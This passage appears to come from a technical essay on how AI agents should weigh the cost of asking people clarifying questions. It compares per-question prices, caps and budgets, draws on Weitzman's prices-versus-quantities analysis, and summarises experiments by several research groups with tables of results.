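Accuracy measures how much the words of the user's final answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. During training, the penalty per question, λ, is 0, 2 or 20 points, and the penalty per word, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points. The word penalty accounts for the effort of reading, so an assistant that lists every possible answer to avoid asking a question still loses points.

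The training method has a model play both sides of the conversation:

1. A simulated user, who knows the intended meaning, puts the ambiguous question to the assistant. The researchers generate 192 conversations per question, with prices chosen at random from the nine combinations.
2. They discard conversations in which the final answer is too inaccurate or the simulated user ignores what the assistant told it.
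3. For each question and pair of prices, they compare four courses of action: a single answer or several, each with or without a clarifying question first. They average the reward of each course over all the meanings the question could have.
4. They take the course with the highest average, pick the best conversation that followed it for each meaning, and train the assistant on its side of those conversations.
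5. They repeat the process with the improved assistant, for three rounds in all.

The averaging in step 3 stops the assistant from learning from lucky guesses. If it correctly guesses that the user means the men's team, that conversation gets a high reward without the assistant asking a question. But the average reward for guessing, taken over both meanings, is much lower.

Berant and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on two sets of questions. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, and PACIFIC contains questions about financial documents that only the assistant can see. The table gives the average reward over all nine price combinations.

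| Assistant | AmbigQA, ambiguous | AmbigQA, clear | PACIFIC, ambiguous | PACIFIC, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with prices in the prompt | −34.5 | −15.0 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| The same, reasoning before it acts | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always gives one answer | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asks, then gives one answer | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained on direct answers only | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
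| Trained with prices | **6.6** | **31.4** | **54.3** | **65.7** |
| Best course in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

The assistant trained with prices scored highest in every column, except against the baseline that picks the best action in hindsight. But these rewards exaggerate the benefit of asking at the right time. The penalty for a question is at most 20 points, while a 20-word answer loses 100 points when β is 5. Much of the untrained assistant's loss therefore comes from listing several answers. On clear questions in AmbigQA, training on direct answers alone produced almost all of the improvement.

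PACIFIC gives a better idea of how much asking is worth. On ambiguous questions, always asking raised the untrained assistant's accuracy from 52.3 to 62.7, so this policy is worthwhile at prices below about 10 points. On clear questions, asking lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 68.9, so it would not be worthwhile even at a price of zero.

### Does behaviour follow the stated price?

An assistant that responds correctly to its input should ask less as λ rises. Berant and colleagues measured how often different models asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA:

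| Price of a question, in points | 0 | 2 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with prices | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, price in the prompt | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, price in the prompt | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the price of a question rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, but its rate fell less sharply than that of the much smaller trained model. Newer models may handle a price in the prompt better, but a designer should test this before relying on one.

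An assistant can reduce its questions by the right amount and still drop the wrong ones, so Berant and colleagues checked individual cases by estimating the best course of action at prices of 0 and 20. Where the decision to ask should have changed, the trained assistant made the right change 45 per cent of the time on AmbigQA and 62 per cent on PACIFIC. Of the changes it made, 49 and 58 per cent respectively were right. It responded much less reliably to the charge for words, making only 9 and 14 per cent of the needed changes. λ therefore gives a designer good control over how much an agent asks, but less over which questions it keeps.

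The trained assistant also adjusted to prices that were not used in training. On both sets of questions, its rate of asking fell smoothly as λ rose, and the rate at each new price was between those at the neighbouring training prices. This supports letting users choose any price within the trained range. A designer who expects much higher prices should include them in training.

### Where the number comes from

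Berant and colleagues take the price as given and suggest that a system could infer it from users' preferences or feedback. A designer can set an initial price in several ways.

Wages are the easiest to obtain. Suppose a developer costs an employer $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute, and a correct checkout is worth $60 more than a faulty one. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the penalty for each minute is 1.50 ÷ 60 = 0.025. A question that takes four minutes to answer and one minute to recover from then has a penalty of 0.125. The answer is worth 0.25, so the agent should ask. If a correct result is worth only $20 more, the penalty rises to 0.375 and the agent should guess. Using a single λ for all tasks would lead to the wrong decision in one of these cases, unless the reward scales with the task's value.

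A wage gives every minute the same price, whether the developer is concentrating or sorting email. It also leaves out the stress that Mark and colleagues measured. And it provides no price for the time of customers or volunteers, because the employer doesn't pay them.

Stated willingness to pay, which Horvitz and Apacible used to price interruptions, can cover these gaps because people's answers can include annoyance as well as lost time. But nobody pays, so the figures may be rough guesses. They also depend on income. An agent choosing which of two equally busy colleagues to ask would tend to pick the poorer one, who would offer less money to be left alone.

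Designers can estimate the price of a request from people's choices instead of asking them hypothetical questions. They can add a button that tells the agent to use its own judgement, and record when people press it. If a developer usually answers questions that the agent values above 0.1 and skips those it values lower, the price of a question for that developer is probably about 0.1. This estimate is only as good as the agent's valuations, and people may skip a question because they don't know the answer or don't realise what depends on it. Krueger and colleagues suggest a more direct method, in which the person sets the query cost during the work.

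The remaining method is to run the agent at several prices and let the user choose from the results. A made-up example could look like this:

| λ per request | Requests per task | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 77% |

A user who picks the third row over the second accepts three more failures per hundred tasks in return for 70 fewer requests, and so values each avoided request at 0.043 failures or more. The fourth row would save another 60 requests but add eight more failures, so a user who rejects it sets a price of at most 0.133 failures per request.

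The table shows what happened at each setting, so the user can make this choice without understanding λ, and the agent's estimates don't need to be accurate. With a table like this, someone using Dong and colleagues' agent at a price of 0.20 would have seen that never asking was better. But the designer needs enough test tasks to measure the success rates, and those tasks have to resemble the user's own work. The table may also miss a rare but serious failure.

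A practical approach is to use wages to find a plausible range, test several prices within it, and let users choose. Designers can then adjust the price for each person based on that person's choices. An agent like the one Berant and colleagues trained can take the adjusted price as input without further training.

### When one person pays and another answers

The person who answers an agent's question is often not the person who benefits from the finished task, although the discussion so far has assumed they are the same. A manager may assign a task to an agent that then questions a developer on another team, or a company may deploy a support agent that asks customers to look up serial numbers.

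Whoever sets the price alone has a reason to set it too low or too high. The company gains from each solved case and loses little when a customer spends ten minutes searching, so it will tend to set λ too low, and the agent will ask too often. The developer on the other team gains little from the manager's task and would prefer a λ so high that the agent never asks, even when it should.

The person who answers knows what an interruption costs them, and the person who owns the task knows what success is worth. λ is the ratio of these two amounts, so each person should supply the one they know. In the wage example, the developer or their team would supply the $1.50 a minute, and the manager would supply the $60.

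The manager and the developer can both still exaggerate. If a manager claims that every task is worth $6,000, the agent will treat the developer's time as almost free. One remedy is to charge the developer's minutes to the manager's budget at the stated rate, so that a manager who inflates a task's value pays for the extra questions. A developer who overstates the cost of their time is harder to catch, but a stated price far above the one implied by their observed choices would be a warning sign. Within an organisation, a common rate per minute would limit exaggeration and stop the agent from preferring to interrupt the colleague with the lowest wage. But it would ignore differences in how busy people are, so the rate should still vary with what the person is doing.

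Customers have no such budget, and a company that uses their time will rarely ask them what it is worth. The designer can at least base the price on customers' own choices, such as how often they abandon a conversation after being asked a question. Dong and colleagues argue that users should always be able to decline a question or tell the agent to proceed without clarification. This option matters most for people who had no part in setting the price, because they can refuse even when the agent calculates that their answer is worth more than their time.

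## Using a cap instead of a price

A designer who doesn't trust any estimate of λ can set an interruption budget instead. A limit of three questions per task is easy to explain to the people who answer them, and software can enforce it. A price doesn't guarantee a limit, because an agent that overestimates the value of its questions will keep asking them at any price below its estimate, as Dong and colleagues' agent did at a price of 0.20 per question.

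The choice between a price and a cap matters only when the designer is uncertain about what each request is worth or what it costs the person. If the designer knew both, a price and a cap could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the first request in a task is worth 0.20, the second 0.10 and the third 0.04, and each costs the person 0.05. The agent makes two requests under either a price of 0.05 per request or a cap of two with no price.

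### When a cap is easier to justify

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two methods for a regulator who can either tax a firm's pollution or cap it, but doesn't know exactly what it costs the firm to emit less. Under a tax, the regulator knows how much the firm will pay to avoid the last unit of pollution but not how much it will emit, and under a cap the reverse is true.

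Weitzman wrote about pollution and industrial output, so applying the result to agents is an analogy. The designer takes the place of the regulator, the agent takes the place of the firm, and requests take the place of pollution. The designer is unsure how much the agent's work would suffer if it asked less. Let s be the rate at which the value of one more request falls as the agent makes more of them, k the rate at which the burden of one more request rises, and σ² the variance of the designer's error about the value. The expected advantage of a price over a cap is then

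σ² · (s − k) / (2s²)

A price is better if the value of each further request falls faster than its burden rises, and a cap is better if the burden rises faster. This rule is an approximation that treats both rates as constant near the best number of requests.

In a made-up example, half of a coding agent's tasks are plain, and successive requests to the developer are worth 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The other half are obscure, and successive requests are worth 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. The agent can tell them apart, but the designer can't. For one developer, every request is a burden of 0.05. Another developer is about to leave for a meeting and can answer two requests at a burden of 0.01 each. Any more will make them late, and the burden of each rises to 0.20. The table shows the average value of the requests per task, minus the developer's burden.

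| | Best single price | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| Every request costs 0.05 | **0.170** | 0.145 |
| Two requests cost 0.01 each, further ones 0.20 | 0.165 | **0.215** |

With the first developer, a price of 0.05 leads the agent to ask the right number of times in both cases, once in a plain task and four times in an obscure one. With the second developer, any price low enough to allow two requests in a plain task also allows four in an obscure one, which a cap of two prevents.

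A rising price would work equally well for the second developer, if it were 0.01 for each of the first two requests and 0.20 for each one after that. Weitzman considered only a single price or a single quantity, arguing that more complicated instructions take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to understand. This is less of an obstacle for a designer, who can write a rising price into an agent's objective in a line of code.

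The designer's uncertainty about the person's burden does not appear in the formula, because it harms both methods equally. Not knowing what a developer's minute is worth is therefore not in itself a reason to choose a cap. Weitzman describes an exception, which applies here if answers are most valuable when people are busiest. During an outage of the online shop, for example, an agent with a fixed price would ask the developer more questions than usual, just when each one did the most harm.

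The analogy is weakest where it treats the agent like Weitzman's firm, which can find out its own costs. An agent may badly misjudge what its questions are worth. This is a better argument for a cap than uncertainty about λ, because under a cap of N the person gets at most N requests, however wrong the agent's estimates are.

### Finding the price that matches a budget

A designer can also start from a budget and work out which price would produce it. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, do this for an agent that carries out household tasks in a simulated home, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. At every step, a second model decides whether the agent acts alone or gets help. Success scores 1, failure scores 0, and each use of help costs λ. The expected score from any point in the task is

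V = S − λM

where S is the probability of success and M is the expected number of times the agent will still use help. (Min and colleagues also give less weight to later steps.)

Getting help now leads to one pair of values, S(help) and M(help), where M(help) includes the present request. Continuing alone leads to another pair, S(alone) and M(alone). Help is worth requesting if S(help) − λM(help) is greater than S(alone) − λM(alone). If asking now increases the total amount of help, this is the same as

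λ < [S(help) − S(alone)] / [M(help) − M(alone)]

The right-hand side is the gain in success divided by the extra help used. Suppose asking now raises the probability of success by 0.3 and the expected number of requests by 1.5, because the answer sometimes leads to a further question. The threshold is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2. At a price of 0.1, asking gains 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, and at a price of 0.25 it loses 0.075. A designer who counted only the present request would set the threshold at 0.3 and let the agent ask too often.

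The extra help can also be negative, if one early question saves several later ones. Asking is then worthwhile at any price, as long as it does not reduce the probability of success. Min and colleagues' formula for the threshold multiplies each M by the matching probability of success, but their equation for V leads to the difference between the M values without those weights, so a designer should check the formula before implementing the method.

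They find the price as follows:

1. The agent attempts each training task 21 times, with help at random steps. The probability of help at each step ranges from 0 to 1 across the attempts. The researchers record how often each situation leads to each other one, with and without help.
2. They train a language model to estimate the probability of success from each situation.
3. They pick a trial value of λ and apply the threshold rule to every situation, again and again, until the decisions stop changing. This also gives the expected amount of help per task.
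4. If that amount is over the budget, they raise λ. If it is under, they lower λ. They then recalculate the decisions.
5. Once the amount matches the budget, they train a model to copy the decisions.

Recalculating the decisions takes only minutes and no further help, so a designer can find policies for several budgets from one set of data. Collecting the data takes a lot of help. Min and colleagues used 1,000 training tasks and gave help at about half of all steps. If people had given that help, they would have had to answer tens of thousands of requests.

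The budget in this method is an average over tasks, whereas an interruption budget applies to each task. Suppose an agent has ten tasks. In five of them, the best request is worth 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and in the other five it is worth nothing. An average budget of 0.3 requests per task allows three requests in total, and any price between 0.2 and 0.3 leads the agent to make the three most valuable ones. A cap of one request per task would allow a request in all ten. An average budget can therefore direct help to the tasks that need it most, but it doesn't prevent the agent from occasionally asking ten times in one task.

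### Why difficulty is a poor guide

A simpler rule is to ask for help whenever the estimated probability of success falls below a threshold. Min and colleagues found that this works for deciding when to abandon a task, but not for choosing the steps at which to get help. A little help raises the estimate above the threshold, so the agent takes over, soon gets into difficulty and asks again. It can repeat this cycle without making much progress. The rule also ignores how much help would improve the chance of success, so the agent asks even when the task will fail with or without help.

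In one test, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30 per cent of tasks when it asked the stronger GPT-4o for help at difficult steps, using help 0.9 times per task. It succeeded in 48 per cent when it asked at random steps, using help 1.2 times per task. The table below shows results for a small Llama model on the harder of two kinds of task, with help from a better-trained version of the same model.

| When the agent gets help | Success rate | Uses of help per task |
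|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random steps | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| At random steps, more often | 50.0% | 2.9 |
| At difficult steps | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| At difficult steps, more often | 42.5% | 1.8 |
| High λ | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Medium λ | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Low λ | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With the medium price, the agent did almost as well as with help at every step, using about an eighth as much help. There were only 40 test tasks, so each one accounts for 2.5 points. The agent completed six more tasks with the medium price than with a similar amount of help at random steps, and one more than with the low price.

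The agent also tended to go over budget. At the low price, Min and colleagues predicted that the agent would use help 1.1 times per task, but it used help 2.2 times. On the easier kind of task, it used 60 to 80 per cent more help than predicted at all three prices. A designer should therefore measure how much help the trained agent uses, and raise λ if it is too much.

The helpers in these experiments were stronger models, a search procedure that compared several possible actions, and, in some tests, ready-made correct solutions. The experiments show that a price can be matched to an average amount of help. Because none of the helpers were people, the experiments provide little evidence of how many requests a person would tolerate.

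### What a small cap costs

Zhang and colleagues tested hard limits by telling each agent how many optional questions it could ask. They tested eight models in customer support for retail, airlines and telecom, and as an online shopping assistant. Simulated users began with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked.

They compared limits of one, two and three questions with no limit, and measured the burden on users by the user-attention cost.

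| Limit | Attention cost saved | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total reward makes the caps look better than they are. Agents scored 49.4 points out of 100 with no limit and 35.4 without asking any optional questions. Asking added only 14 points, and limiting agents to one question removed about half of that gain.

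The savings are also smaller if the designer counts the exchanges that the service's rules require, which the caps did not cover. With each of these exchanges counted as one unit of cost, the three caps saved 38, 27 and 17 per cent.

From these results, Zhang and colleagues calculated a break-even price, at which a user would be equally well off with or without the cap. The average conversation used 4.42 units of attention without a cap and 2.84 with a cap of three questions. The cap therefore saved 1.58 units but lost 2.8 points out of 100, or 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the break-even price is 0.028 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.018. For a cap of one question, it is 0.022. Users who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention are better off with a cap.

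Comparing the limits shows the range of prices each one implies. On these averages, having no limit is best at prices below about 0.018. A limit of two questions is best from there to about 0.033, a limit of one is best up to about 0.058, and above that the agent should ask nothing. A designer who picks a cap of one has in effect decided that avoiding a unit of attention cost is worth between three and six points of reward.

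### Asking the agent to limit itself

A softer alternative is to tell the agent to ask sparingly and concisely. In the same experiment, this instruction saved 16 per cent of the attention cost and lost 2.4 points. A cap of three questions saved more than twice as much and lost 2.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule so that an agent asked a clarifying question only if it expected the answer to make it sufficiently more certain of what the user wanted. Without a cap, the rule did not reduce attention cost. In a further test, three GPT models using the rule with a cap asked about as often as they did with the cap alone, but earned 4.6 fewer points at equal attention cost. The agents' estimates of a question's value were uncorrelated with the judge's scores.

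This adaptation measured certainty about the user's wishes rather than the effect on the task, so the result is only weak evidence against the original method. But it illustrates the weak point in the analogy with Weitzman's firm. When an agent's estimates are poor, a plain cap can work better than a rule that depends on them.

Telling an agent about a cap can even lead it to ask more questions. The shopping assistants averaged only 1.28 questions with no limit, and their attention cost rose by 10 per cent with a limit of three. Software that blocks questions can't increase their number, so the increase must have come from mentioning the limit in the prompt.

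### Different caps for different agents

Some models gained much more from their questions than others. The table compares asking with no limit to asking nothing, and shows how many points of reward each model gained per unit of attention cost. The last column gives the best limit at λ = 0.03.

| Model | Points gained by asking | Points per unit, no limit | Points per unit, limit of three | Best limit |
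|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 23.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 29.7 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1 |

Models that ask more useful questions should have higher limits. A designer who looked only at how often models asked might give the higher limits to those whose questions helped less. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Choosing the best limit for each model added an average of 0.9 points over the best common limit.

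The right cap also depends on how much an agent can learn from one question. In the shopping task, a cap of one question kept 93 per cent of the gain from asking, partly because agents asked about several preferences in one message. In the three support areas, the same cap kept only 20 to 35 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a research task in which the user gave one clue per question. In that task, limits of one to eight questions cut the attention cost by 16 per cent but reduced the score from 32.7 to 29.6, so at λ = 0.03 the agents did better with no limit.

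The effect of a cap also depends on how readily users volunteer information. In a small test on 60 support tasks, a limit of one question cut GPT-6-Astra's score from 78 to 58 when users gave details only on request. Under the benchmarks' original instructions, where users needed less questioning, the score fell only from 88 to 86. Nobody has established which kind of simulated user is more realistic, so a designer should choose the cap using conversations with the people the agent will serve.

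### Reviewing questions before the agent asks them

An agent with a cap can still waste a question on something the user has already told it. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with memory-guided review. Before the agent sends an optional question, a separate call to the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said, a summary of the task so far, and recent tool results. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. A blocked question doesn't count towards the cap.

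At the same cap, review reduced attention cost by 12.7 per cent and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20 per cent of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5 per cent of those scored 8 or higher. At equal attention cost, review made no detectable difference to reward. Review added about 1.8 model calls and eight seconds to each conversation.

Without the memory, the reviewer removed good and bad questions at similar rates. In telecom support, 36 per cent of GPT-6-Astra's questions about the phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory. Showing the reviewer more of the recent conversation cut this to 18 per cent, and giving it the full memory cut it to 1 per cent.

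In the shopping task, however, review made the agents miss more of what they needed to know. Each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out. Agents with a cap and no review learned 28.3 per cent of them on average, and agents with review learned 22.6 per cent. Part of the drop came from asking fewer questions, but the share was still 2.9 percentage points lower with review among agents that asked equally often.

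The reviewer treated information about what the shop offered as information about what the shopper wanted. For example, it could block a question about the shopper's waist size because a product page listed the available sizes. Almost 95 per cent of the questions it blocked concerned requirements that the shopper had not yet revealed, about the same share as among the questions it approved. A designer relying on the average value of the agent's questions would still have seen an improvement, because that average includes only the questions the agent asks.

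Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to justify every block by citing an earlier answer from the user, naming a tool that had returned the answer itself, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. With three GPT models, this raised recall from 27.9 to 33.2 per cent and reward from 40.0 to 45.2 points. In retail support trials, the same rule appeared to lower reward by 9.4 points, although the estimate was very uncertain, so the researchers used it only for shopping. A designer would have to test such a rule on each kind of task.

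### Stakes and timing

A cap stays the same whether a mistake would cost $6 or $6,000, but a price lets the agent ask more questions when a mistake would cost more, if the reward reflects that cost.

An agent with a cap may also use up its questions before it reaches the most important one. Suppose the coding agent has a cap of one question and asks about the colour of a button, where an answer is worth 0.02. It then can't ask about discounts, where an answer would be worth 0.25. With a price of 0.1 and no cap, it would have skipped the first question and asked the second.

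An agent that plans ahead can avoid this by saving its last request. If there is a 0.4 probability that a question worth 0.25 will come up later, using the request now gives up 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 on average, so the agent should ask now only if the answer is worth more than 0.1. An agent with a cap therefore still needs a price, but it has to work one out itself, and its estimate may be worse than the designer's.

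Zhang and colleagues' results give only indirect evidence of how often this happens. In telecom support, GPT-6-Astra gained 12.8 points when the limit rose from one question to two, and another 5.9 when it rose to three, so the tighter limits must have blocked some useful questions. Some agents kept trying to ask questions after reaching the limit, until the software sent the user a fixed message saying the agent could make no further progress. But the experiment did not test whether an early, less useful question had displaced a better one.

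A designer can reduce these problems by combining a price with limits. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, points out that a price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity beats either method alone, since a pure price and a pure quantity are both special cases of the combination. For an agent, the ceiling can be high enough to matter only when the agent's estimates are badly wrong. The price then mostly determines which questions the agent asks.

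The floor would be a set of mandatory requests, such as a confirmation before the agent deletes data or makes a payment. In his original paper, Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering that number is better than offering a price for flights and risking too few. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' agents could still make the confirmations required by the service's rules after using up their optional questions.

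## Counting the whole system's cost when agents share one person

A price or a cap on requests treats each agent as if it had the person to itself. But a developer may have one agent working on the checkout and another building a daily sales report. If both ask a question at once and each answer takes five minutes, one of the agents waits ten minutes. A fixed query cost doesn't include that wait, since it charges both agents the same amount. It also leaves out the cost of searching for an answer and the time people later spend checking and repairing the work.

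An objective that counts the whole system's cost includes these costs. Wang and colleagues modeled several agents that share one person and worked out how the agents should act to minimize the total cost.

### The model

Each agent has one task and is missing one piece of information it needs. It finishes once it has that information and has completed its independent work, meaning the steps that don't depend on that information.

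In each time period, an agent can search once, do one unit of independent work, or wait. The person is available with probability a, and can then answer one question. An agent can keep working or searching while its question is pending, and the system withdraws the question if a search succeeds. A central controller decides what each agent does and which question the person answers.

The total cost is the sum over all tasks of

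w · (periods until finished) + c · (searches) + λ(notify) · (questions sent) + λ(answer) · (answers received)

where w is the cost of delaying the task by one period and c is the cost of a search. The last two terms make up the price of a request. A designer has to express all four costs in the same unit, such as dollars.

### How long to keep searching

The agent doesn't know whether the answer is in the files. Let p be the probability that it is there, and α the probability that one search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

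q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that k searches miss it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability of k failures for any reason. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30, the second with probability 0.15 ÷ 0.70 = 0.21, and the third with probability 0.075 ÷ 0.55 = 0.14. The probability falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

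Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no independent work left needs only two thresholds, both of which count failed searches. One tells the agent when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching after it has asked, while the person is unavailable. At that stage, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) · (λ(answer) + w/a) > c

because a successful search saves the person the work of replying and saves the agent an average wait of 1/a periods. Suppose w and λ(answer) are both 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. A successful search then saves 3, so searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 0.033. The fifth search, at 0.043, passes this test, and the sixth, at 0.022, does not.

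The threshold for asking also depends on the price of notifying the person:

| λ(notify) | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

At a price of 1.5, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. At a price of 60, it makes a sixth search before asking, because a successful search would still avoid the notification. It would skip that search if it had already sent the question. A rule such as "search five times before asking" is therefore right only for some prices.

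### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

In the model, having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask quickly. The table shows expected total costs when p is 0.5, both parts of the request price are 1, and a single search settles whether the answer is in the files. The other values are as before.

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is unavailable |
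|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

An agent with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching. An agent with other work has to delay that work to search, but if it asks the person instead, the answer may arrive while it works. If the agent asks at once, the probability that the person has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the task finishes sooner. With these costs, having other work changes the agent's best decision only if p is between 0.42 and 0.525. If notifying the person cost 3 instead of 1, the agent should search first whether or not it had other work.

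The case for asking early also depends on whether the agent can withdraw the question. Some interfaces treat a question as a handoff, after which the agent stops looking for the answer. In the second row of the table, asking at once would then cost 4.00, so the agent should search first. Allowing withdrawal lowers the best achievable cost from 3.60 to 3.55. It saves 0.75 in delay and 0.05 in searches but adds 0.50 in notifications and 0.25 in answers.

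Wang and colleagues found similar effects when agents could search repeatedly. One more unit of work raised the expected number of answers from the person in at least 88 per cent of settings. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in every setting. It also increased the number of questions the person answered in 19 to 40 per cent of settings, depending on the amount of work and α. In those settings, a designer who ranks agents by how rarely they ask would reject the policy with the lower total cost.

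A withdrawn question can still take up a person's time and attention, depending on how it reaches them. A question that appears silently in a list may take almost none if the agent removes it before anyone looks, but an alert on the developer's phone has already interrupted them.

### Which question to answer first

The person could answer questions in order of a score that each agent computes from its own task, such as its urgency or the chance that a search will succeed. Wang and colleagues prove that no score of this kind always gives the best order. In their counterexample, the person is always available, one search settles whether the answer is in the files, a search costs 0.01, and each part of the request price is 0.05. The tasks have no independent work left. To make the example concrete, suppose they are these:

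| Task | Cost of one period's delay | Chance that the answer is in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 4 | 0.75 |
| Sales report | 1 | 0.10 |
| Page layout | 0.5 | 0 |

The total cost depends on which question the person answers first:

| Tasks waiting | Checkout first | Sales report first | Page layout first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout and sales report | **6.100** | 6.135 | – |
| All three | 7.650 | **7.360** | 7.860 |

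When only the checkout and sales report agents need answers, the person should answer the urgent checkout question first. Adding the page layout question reverses this order, even though the other two tasks haven't changed. If the person starts with the checkout, the other two agents will probably still need answers afterwards. But while the person answers the sales report question, the checkout agent will probably find its own answer, so the person can move on to the page layout.

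Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated random sets of three tasks and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly deserved the first answer. Adding the third task reversed the order of the first two in 2.0 per cent of these sets, and changed which question the person should answer first in only 0.8 per cent. A simple score may therefore be good enough for ordering questions that agents have already sent. Each agent still has to decide whether to send a question in the first place, and that decision should depend on how many other agents need the person.

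### The pairwise price of shared attention

Finding the best plan for many tasks exactly is impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues instead solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. If V(i) is the lowest expected cost of task i when it has the person to itself, and V(i, j) is the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the person, then the pairwise price of shared attention is

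V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

In the example above, the checkout alone costs 4.10 and the sales report alone costs 1.10. Together they cost 6.10, so the pairwise price is 0.90. If neither agent can search or do other work, the price is the lower delay cost times the average wait for the person. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods, so the price is 2.

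The controller estimates the cost of a situation by adding the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions that minimise the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what remains. For the three tasks above, the estimate is 7.70, whereas the true minimum is 7.36. The controller still makes the right choice, because at most two tasks will need an answer after the first reply, and the estimate is exact for two.

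### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues tested this policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, small enough to compute the optimal cost for comparison.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| The same without pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
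| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |

The savings of 18 to 31 per cent are relative to three crude rules, two of which never search. The controller can achieve most of those savings without pairwise prices by weighing delay, searches and questions for each task separately. Pairwise prices save more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations, their average saving rose from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48.

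A further test used language-model agents, each running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline the agent had not been told. It could search a packet of documents, most of them misleading, or ask a scripted person. The table shows the average cost over ten sets of four tasks in each setting.

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without pairwise prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
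|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | **12.6** | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | **13.4** | **13.4** | **13.4** | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | **31.5** | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | **40.3** | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Pairwise prices made a clear difference only in the last row, where a search had a 0.24 chance of success. A successful search would save an agent with no other work 4.5 (0.5 for the reply and 4 for the average wait). The search was therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 to that agent, which is below its cost of 1.5. But a successful search also frees the person for the other agents. Pairwise prices include this benefit, and with them the agents searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set, compared with no searches and 4.0 questions without them.

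The average saving in that setting was 11.2 per cent, but it varied widely between the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2 points. The model's prediction of 9.4 per cent is more reliable. The agents made no mistakes in their 640 supplier choices, so the test provides little evidence about how the policy would perform with agents that misread documents.

Agents in the model never get wrong information or act on a guess, so the model cannot show the harm from asking too little. The controller has to know p, α and a, and errors in these estimates can raise the system's cost. When the controller underestimated the person's availability by 0.2, its cost was 0.74 per cent above the optimum on average and 10.3 per cent in the worst case. Ignoring pairwise prices worked better in that test. Central control may also be hard to arrange if the agents come from different companies and can't share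 their queues.

### When a queue builds up

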